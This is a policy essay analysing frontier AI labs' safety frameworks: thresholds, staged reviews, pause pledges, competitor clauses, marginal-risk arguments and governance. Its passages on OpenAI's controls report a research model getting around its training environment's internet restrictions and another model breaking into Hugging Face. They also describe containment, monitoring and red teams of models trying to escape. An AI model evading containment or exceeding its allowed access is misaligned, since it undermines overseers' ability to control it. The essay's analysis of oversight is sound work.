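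Anthropic's policy has two sets of responses: those the company plans to carry out whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt but won't commit to adopting on its own. The two sets differ little for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises specific measures, such as classifiers and payments to people who report ways around them, and it expects these to meet its recommendation for the industry.

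For automated research, there is a large gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that using its models or stealing their weights would not make even attackers backed by leading states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is mostly a list of projects. Anthropic will complete ambitious research on security, log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and improve its internal search for jailbreaks until it outperforms the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It will also publish reports on this work for an external reviewer to examine.

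Anthropic's finding in November triggered this response. The measures are useful, but a lab can carry out every project on the list and still be unable to make the argument. The table in the policy also sets no dates for them. Concrete plans go in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its progress on them publicly. That puts some pressure on the company to meet the goals, but work on a model doesn't have to stop when a goal is late.

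### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI described separate safety reviews for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, because a combination that is adequate at one stage may be inadequate at another.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Models train on virtual machines in an isolated network, without live internet access. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape or contact agents they are supposed to be kept apart from. This tests the containment against attackers about as capable as the models inside it.

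Internal deployment is riskier because OpenAI's employees give models real work. A model may then have access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the same account. OpenAI can't contain a model as tightly here without making it useless, so the company relies more on alignment, controls built into the system and live monitoring. It watches in particular for models that bypass restrictions or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. External deployment then gives many more people access.

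A staged review keeps a model where it is until somebody finds that it is safe enough to move to the next stage, whereas a capability threshold lets work continue until somebody finds that the model is dangerous. If evaluators are slow or disagree, a lab using staged reviews therefore has to wait. A staged review also catches dangers for which nobody wrote a threshold. Its weak point is the standard for passing, because a lab that is free to set that standard afresh for each model has a procedure but has not promised any particular response.

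OpenAI has begun to require a written argument for safety during the research stage too. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that level of rigour an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would codify the practice.

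About six weeks later, the requirement had been put into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. This is a useful way to enforce a promise because researchers can't do ordinary work without the approval. But OpenAI had recently said that safety cases for AI could not easily match those in older industries, so an approved one may fall well short of what an aviation engineer would expect.

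Some decisions still rely on less formal judgment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that staff track signs of misalignment during training and use them to help decide whether to continue or modify it. The signs are useful, but tracking them doesn't commit staff to a particular response.

### Making a response executable

A response is executable if the people on duty can carry it out without first debating what it means. They need to know what to do, who must do it and by when. The safeguards must already exist, and everyone must know what would allow work to resume.

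OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 meets much of this standard. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security reports that these teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule therefore names an action and a deadline, and it defaults to a pause when the teams are unsure. Its weakness is that three teams share responsibility, so each can wait for the others.

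In September an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions in its training environment. The monitoring system detected it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI attributed part of the problem to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The company has since built a system that can stop a job within 35 seconds of an instruction. This fixes the mechanical failure, but the 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring system has decided to stop the job. If people are again unsure whether to stop it, most of the delay will remain. Giving one named person the duty to stop a run, without needing permission, would do more to reduce that delay.

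Building safeguards in advance is also difficult. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to start on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding. This works only if the forecast is right. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safer rule would require the safeguards for every new frontier model unless the lab can show that it doesn't need them. The safeguards can use considerable computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. But a lab that hasn't built its safeguards can face delays. In August a significant number of OpenAI's jobs stayed paused because engineers still had to upgrade the environments they ran in.

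A condition for resuming work is better than a date. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in August that work would stay stopped until the new requirements were met. A date would have let work restart even if the repairs were unfinished. However, someone has to be able to check the condition. OpenAI's largest run was to wait for "more evidence of alignment", which could mean almost any amount. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that when the company restarted training on 1 October after the September incident, it cut the models off from the internet. An engineer can test whether models are cut off. A complete condition would also have required staff to show that they could stop a run promptly.

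Amazon's promise that its development team will "apply appropriate safeguards" shows how much a drafter may have to add. It names an owner, although the team that built the model has an obvious interest in finding modest safeguards appropriate. It gives no deadline, no specific action and no condition for resuming. The following version is an illustration, with invented numbers, and no company has adopted it:

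> Before we start training any new frontier model, the head of security will prepare an isolated network and show in a drill that staff can move a model there within 24 hours. If evaluators find that a model meets the cyber threshold, or cannot rule it out, the head of security will move it to that network within 24 hours and withdraw everyone's access except the evaluators'. The head of training will stop all training of the model by the same deadline. Training may resume, only inside the isolated network, after a red team has tried for ten working days to escape from the network or copy the weights and failed. Wider internal use may resume after the red team has repeated the exercise with the tools and access that employees would give the model, and has failed again. Release must wait until outside testers have also failed in all of 59 independent attempts to obtain a working attack from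 the model despite the proposed safeguards. The head of security will publish the results before each step. If a test is late, the restrictions stay in place.

The illustration has a separate condition for each stage because the dangers differ. The lab can learn little from refusal training about whether the model can escape, or from a secure network about what customers could do. The illustration uses 59 attempts because that is the number needed to rule out a success rate of 5 percent.

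Anthropic objects to this kind of detail on the grounds that AI is changing too fast for a lab to specify in advance which safeguards a future model will need. That is a good reason not to fix the final safeguards years ahead, but a much weaker reason to leave the first day's action open, because a lab already knows how to cut off a model's network access and stop a training run. The detailed version will cause some false alarms, and the lab could lose at least ten working days of training to each one. A lab unwilling to accept those delays could shorten the red team's exercise or raise the threshold, but it should do so openly and before it has a result to explain away. If staff can't move a model within 24 hours, the drill will reveal this while the lab still has time to fix the network.

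## Exceptions that let a lab proceed

A lab whose model has met a trigger can still go ahead without breaking its policy. It can invoke a clause that relaxes its duties when a competitor is less careful, argue that its model adds little to a danger that other models already pose, or change the policy before the response is due. Labs tend to defend all three by arguing, sometimes correctly, that stopping alone would hurt them a great deal and make nobody safer.

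### Competitor clauses

OpenAI published the best-known competitor clause in April 2025, when it announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

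Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can see whether it has happened. The promise to stay more protective than the competitor does little if the competitor has hardly any safeguards, since OpenAI could then drop most of its own and still keep its word. The clause also leaves open how long an adjustment would last, so a drafter who borrows it should add that the old requirements return once the competitor improves its safeguards.

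Google DeepMind included a broader version in its February 2025 framework, under which its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This version covers the whole policy and doesn't require any particular event. Meta's framework of the same month built the comparison into the threshold, because a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a competitor's model offers the same help, Meta's model doesn't meet that threshold, so Meta needs no exception. Readers looking for exceptions in a framework should therefore check its threshold definitions too. Either company may have changed this wording since.

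### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one lab's model adds to the risk other labs' models already pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

The marginal-risk argument is sound in a simple case, but risk can accumulate when labs use it repeatedly. If a would-be poisoner can get the same instructions from another lab's model, refusing him protects nobody. But suppose existing models give an attacker a 10 percent chance of success and a new model raises it to 12 percent. The lab reports a marginal risk of two percentage points and releases the model. The next lab starts from 12 percent and raises the chance to 14 percent. After five such releases, the chance has doubled to 20 percent, although each release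 added only two points.

A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. But a lab loses most of the benefit if it uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide whether to release it.

The argument also suits some dangers much better than others. Withholding one model may do little to prevent misuse, because a customer bent on misuse can switch to a competitor's model. But a lab that loses control of its own model creates a separate danger. Suppose two labs each run an independent 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent, so the second lab adds 0.99 points, only a hundredth of a point less than if its competitor posed no risk. A drafter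 who wants a competitor clause could therefore apply it to misuse by customers but not to loss of control.

If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and uses the marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation, and its board must approve the decision. These duties resemble the ones Painter recalls from the earliest proposals, and they make it harder to use the argument quietly. However, Anthropic sets no level of total risk above which it can't use the argument, so it could do so even if the total risk were intolerable.

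### Changing the policy

A lab can also remove the requirement. Anthropic provides the clearest examples, partly because it publishes its policy changes and its own shortfalls. Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year on its page of policy updates. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and the evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy required. The next version of the policy relaxed both rules.

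Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, and its technical reasons for the changes were plausible. But in both cases it missed a requirement and then loosened it, and an outsider would see the same sequence if the reasons were poor.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before putting it into force for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4. The standard was part of the safeguards Anthropic required for models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons. It already exempted Anthropic from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by finding a universal jailbreak. That may be right, but the argument would have been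 more convincing if Anthropic had made it before it was about to need the change.

Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so a looser requirement can apply as soon as it is published. A drafter could add a notice period for changes that loosen a requirement. For example, such a change might take effect only after 90 days, which is soon enough for most honest corrections, and never apply to a model that has already met a trigger. Changes that tighten a requirement could still apply immediately.

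The law doesn't fully close this gap, because Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 and similar laws in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could abandon a promise about internal use in its main policy without breaking the promises the state enforces.

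### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

When Anthropic introduced its policy in September 2023, it said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Even then, Anthropic's pledge to pause had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent, but required the company to consult governments first. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the pledge but added a footnote under which it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press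 the US government to regulate.

Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to halt whenever its safeguards are inadequate. Its promises to delay are now in Appendix A and depend on what competitors do. They also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger them. The table gives the commitments in version 3.4, which are the same as in version 3.0, and adds a final row for the case they leave out.

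| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk, as far as it can tell |
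| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one of them has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The most likely case is probably the one in which Anthropic has promised nothing. If even one competitor is careless, Anthropic no longer has to match the careful ones. When Anthropic is ahead, it has to delay only while it has a significant lead, and delaying uses up that lead.

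The standard of evidence also makes it easier to proceed. Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence before it has to delay, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. Under an "unable to rule out" standard, the same uncertainty would require a delay.

Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that these commitments don't prevent Anthropic from pausing in other cases, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic said this clarified what was already true. A lab can pause without its own policy's permission, so the addition shows the company's attitude but doesn't add a commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

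Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July, seems to be the latest. On 12 November, Zinner found nothing on the company's policy page newer than the August Risk Report. But the policy may soon change again. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing, reports that the company's 2 November prospectus allowed for a rewrite. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a new framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

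Appendix A came closer to applying than before when Anthropic found in November that it had met its automated-research threshold. The finding rests on expected future models, so the company may "imminently" have a highly capable one. But the commitment about its lead binds Anthropic only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to show for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The finding therefore probably doesn't require any delay.

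### Was the pledge ever a commitment?

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful lab pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. Anthropic also blamed governments' shift toward "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth", in a statement quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

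Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, advocated the change. According to thezvi, he now thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He had already expressed doubts about voluntary promises in 2024, so this is less of a reversal than it seems.

Anthropic's argument depends on how much influence it would lose by pausing and how much good it would do with that influence, and a company is likely to get both estimates wrong in its own favour. The argument also assumes that a pause wouldn't persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic's own record gives some reason to doubt this. By its account, summarised by thezvi, its policy prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and the idea later became part of state law. But a competitor gives up far less by writing a framework than by pausing, so this is weak evidence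 that a pause would persuade others to stop.

The critics' main complaint is about trust. thezvi argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises when they made important decisions, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both among labs and between labs and governments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts the company's reasoning and finds that more worrying, because nobody had to lie for Anthropic to drop the pledge once it became a disadvantage. The post notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it withdrew it, but concedes that this doesn't show causation.

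On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its lower threshold for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic was already publishing reports of this kind, so the pledge was not about to stop a model. The company says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful competitors carried on.

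Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it, but when it could already foresee that keeping it would be hard. This was more honest than waiting for a bad result, and thezvi thanks the company for saying so in advance. Outsiders can infer little from the withdrawal about whether Anthropic would have paused, though it gives some reason to think that it would not have.

Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards that the pledge required while it was in force, so it goes too far to say that the pledge was never a commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It also notes that the first policy's procedural commitments, such as appointing an officer responsible for the policy, survived in later versions. The pledge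 evidently committed Anthropic to prepare, at moderate expense, but nobody found out whether it also committed the company to halt.

In October 2026 Calvin listed version 3.0 among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which included strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of the company's Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, although he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The choices are good evidence about the people now in charge, but a pre-committed response is meant to work even if those people change their minds or leave.

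The following month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He added that if Anthropic came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei would notice that this had happened, or why he would then stop. In that statement, Amodei says what Anthropic would do, but not what evidence would change his mind or who else could judge it.

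Even so, Anthropic will sometimes act alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October prospectus that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. But a month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks without waiting for competitors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

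### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one example, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. If people believed this, they would stay away and the government would need no dams. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, even if the government meant what it said.

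Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can make a promise believable by giving up its freedom to break it, or by making a breach harmful enough to itself, and so can gain from having fewer options. A lab that can amend its policy quickly has kept nearly all of its options, so its promises are harder to believe.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a lab. Its evaluators have just found a dangerous capability, and it must halt or proceed. The figures are losses to the lab itself, so lower is better.

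| | Rivals halt | Rivals proceed |
|---|---|---|
| The lab halts | 20 | 50 |
| The lab proceeds | 30 | 30 |

Halting hurts the lab more when rivals proceed because it loses customers and staff to them. If rivals halt, the lab prefers to halt too, because it loses 20 by halting and 30 by proceeding. If they proceed, it prefers to proceed, because it loses 30 by proceeding and 50 by halting. Now suppose the lab has promised to halt and loses a further *b* if it breaks its word. Its loss from proceeding is then 30 + *b*, so it halts alone only if *b* is greater than 20.

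To see the time inconsistency, suppose that rivals are certain to proceed and that a promise people believe gains the lab 25 in advance, through easier recruitment and friendlier regulators. If the lab makes the promise and keeps it, its net loss is 50 − 25 = 25, which is less than the 30 it would lose if it had never promised, so it should want to bind itself. But by the time the result arrives, the lab already has the 25 and can't lose it. It then compares a loss of 50 from keeping the promise with a loss of 30 + *b* from breaking it, and if *b* is only 5, it proceeds. Recruits and regulators who expect this won't believe the promise, so the lab never gets the 25 and ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

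Anthropic's withdrawal looks partly like time inconsistency and partly like a response to new information. Anthropic could object that its circumstances changed, since competition grew and federal regulation didn't arrive, and a plan that fails because of new information isn't strictly time-inconsistent. But it had foreseen careless competitors by October 2024, when it wrote a clause to cover them. Drafters can reduce this ambiguity by listing in advance which changes in circumstances would justify loosening the promise.

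### Two labs waiting for each other

Suppose two labs both face the costs in the table, with no penalty for breaking a promise. If both halt, each lab's cost is 20, and it would rise to 30 if that lab alone switched to proceeding. If both proceed, each lab's cost is 30, and it would rise to 50 if that lab alone halted. Both outcomes are stable because neither lab gains by changing course alone. If one halts and the other proceeds, the outcome is not stable, because either lab could lower its cost by copying the other.

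Here both labs prefer to halt together, but neither is confident that the other will halt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would proceed even if it were sure that the other would halt. If a lab thinks that its rival will halt with probability *q*, its expected loss from halting is 20*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 − 30*q*. That is less than the loss of 30 from proceeding only if *q* is more than two thirds, so both labs proceed if each thinks the other is as likely to halt as not.

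A modest penalty for breaking a promise makes this easier. If *b* is 10, the lab won't halt alone, but it will halt if it thinks its rival is more than one third likely to halt. More rivals make it harder. Suppose a lab has four rivals who decide independently, and it loses 20 by halting if all four also halt, and 50 otherwise. To halt, it would need to think each rival about 90 percent likely to halt.

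The best defence of Appendix A is that Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is believable, because Anthropic would probably want to match them anyway. If competitors make the same promise, all the labs can reach the better outcome. But labs that each wait for strong evidence about the others may all carry on indefinitely, so they need a common stopping date and a way to check that everyone has stopped. Amodei has proposed outside evaluators who work inside each lab with access like an employee's, and they could do some of the checking. However, Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given these evaluators the full access they promised.

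The table leaves out harm to anyone except the labs. Suppose a lab's decision to proceed also imposes an expected harm of 100 on the public. The lab still halts alone only if it would lose more than 20 by breaking its word, whether the harm to others is 1 or 1,000.

If halting alone would prevent the whole 100 in harm, the public gains far more than the extra 20 that the lab loses. But if rivals would cause most of the harm anyway and a lone halt would prevent only 10, the lab's extra loss exceeds the harm prevented, and Anthropic's argument for going ahead is right. The dispute over exceptions therefore depends heavily on how much harm a lone halt would prevent, which the lab has a financial reason to underestimate. A lone halt may prevent little harm from misuse that a competitor's model would enable just as well, but it would probably prevent nearly all the harm from a model that might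 escape its own developer's control.

Legal liability would make the lab factor some of this harm into its decision. If the lab expected to pay for a quarter of the 100, proceeding would cost it 55, and it would halt alone even if it had promised nothing. In his November essay, Amodei supports keeping existing liability law alongside new regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks liability isn't enough on its own. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and the worst catastrophes could cause far more harm than that.

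## Who decides, and who can overrule them

Suppose an evaluator finds, two weeks before release, that her lab's next model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. She can report the result but has no authority to delay the release. At Anthropic and OpenAI, that decision belongs largely to the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue. Others see the result before the chief executive decides, and a few of them can refuse to proceed.

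### From the evaluator's desk to the chief executive

Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts assess the risk and draft the Risk Report. The company then asks other employees to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and it usually consults trusted outside experts. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic will do with the model. They then send their decision, the report and the employees' criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up so that people with no financial stake in the company could elect some of its directors.

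The officer's duties include approving decisions about development and release, so the officer could in principle block a decision by refusing to approve it. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, whether the chief executive can dismiss the officer, or what happens if the two disagree. A drafter who wants this veto to be effective should specify that the lab will pause development or release if either of them objects, and that only the board can remove the officer.

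The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Either body can then stop the company by withholding approval. However, the policy does not specify who judges how large a role the argument played, and the two executives approve the report in which it would appear. If they justified the same decision mainly by the strength of the safeguards, the board and the Trust would have no vote. Anthropic could close this gap by letting the Trust call for a vote on any report.

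The evaluator's result may also arrive between Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the company releases a significantly more capable model in the meantime, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model that only employees use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The policy doesn't require these separate analyses to go through the same sequence of criticism, approval and notification. Anthropic promises to brief the Trust regularly, but the directors could learn about a risky internal model weeks after employees started using it.

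Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, evaluation results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more research. The group also reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

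The advisory group can't block anything. OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The leaders also appoint its chair and members for renewable one-year terms, so a member who opposes a profitable release has some reason to worry about being reappointed. OpenAI did not name the members when it published these rules in April 2025, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported. In its November 2026 account of its staged reviews, OpenAI wrote that the group may review the findings at each stage, but did not commit to having it do so.

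The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Under the framework, the committee can examine decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release, and it confirmed that power in October 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its restructuring. But the framework doesn't require the chief executive to get the committee's consent before deciding, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in, possibly after customers have the model.

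Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was stricter on this point. A model that had reached a threshold could go on general release only after an appropriate governance body had found the safety argument adequate, so general release would be delayed if that body did nothing. The framework gave three internal councils as examples of such bodies but didn't specify which would decide or whether executives could overrule it, and the experts who advised the Future of Life Institute still couldn't tell in 2026.

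### Has any of them refused?

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Neither article attributes the decision to the advisory group or the board committee. The finding may have passed through both, as intended under the framework, or executives may have acted before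 either body had to.

If nobody is known to have used a veto, executives may be taking care never to bring a weak case to the committee that holds it, or they may have learned that the committee refuses nothing. A lab could help outsiders tell which by publishing each year how many of its advisers' recommendations its leaders rejected and how often the board stepped in. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a release but not the advisory group's recommendation, so readers can't tell whether Altman followed it.

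### What employees can do

Employees can object only to what they know about. Anthropic shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were to receive the unredacted report. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the evidence was highly sensitive. As a result, fewer people can notice if the public version omits something important, a check the policy explicitly relies on. OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, but they first have to suspect that there is something worth requesting.

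An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously. The employee can choose the recipient, and at least one option is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It notifies the board promptly if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director, but there is no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, the other decision-maker. OpenAI's framework also lets any employee raise concerns and promises an investigation, but leaves the details to a separate policy.

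Reporting channels are built for breaches of the rules. If the two executives at Anthropic follow every step and then make a reckless decision, nobody has broken the policy, so there is nothing to report. A worried evaluator would do better to raise concerns earlier, when employees criticise the draft, because their criticism goes to the board and the Trust along with the decision. A lab could strengthen this route with little effort by letting the people who ran the tests attach a signed dissent that nobody may edit.

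An employee can also go public. Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement terms to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns, or from disclosing that such terms exist. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms for departing staff in 2024, after Vox reported that people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. These promises cover criticism, but an employee who publishes test results to support it may still breach a duty of confidentiality.

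California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report to the authorities a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who evaluates models for dangerous capabilities is probably covered, but an engineer in another department who comes across the results may not be.

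### Reviewers and embedded evaluators

Outside reviewers can't overrule anyone at Anthropic either, but they can embarrass the company. Anthropic must obtain a review when a Risk Report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review of any report. Anthropic found in November that it had met the threshold, but it based that finding on expected future models, so it could still argue that no existing model makes a review compulsory. METR has reviewed parts of two reports anyway.

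The review comes after the executives have decided. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days, so a reviewer who takes the full time could publish 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later. That would help most in the marginal-risk cases, where the directors have a vote and could use an independent opinion.

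Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on a conservative commentary site, argues that such independence is hollow because shared funding and old friendships tie the whole field of AI safety to Anthropic's founders. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic's reports counts against that view. But the field is small, and Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules don't mention donors shared by a reviewer and the company's founders.

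Embedded evaluators work inside the lab, so they don't have to rely on a finished report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them employee-like access. METR's study of Anthropic's pace used the company's internal data.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see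 unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

This is more access than outside testers usually get, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

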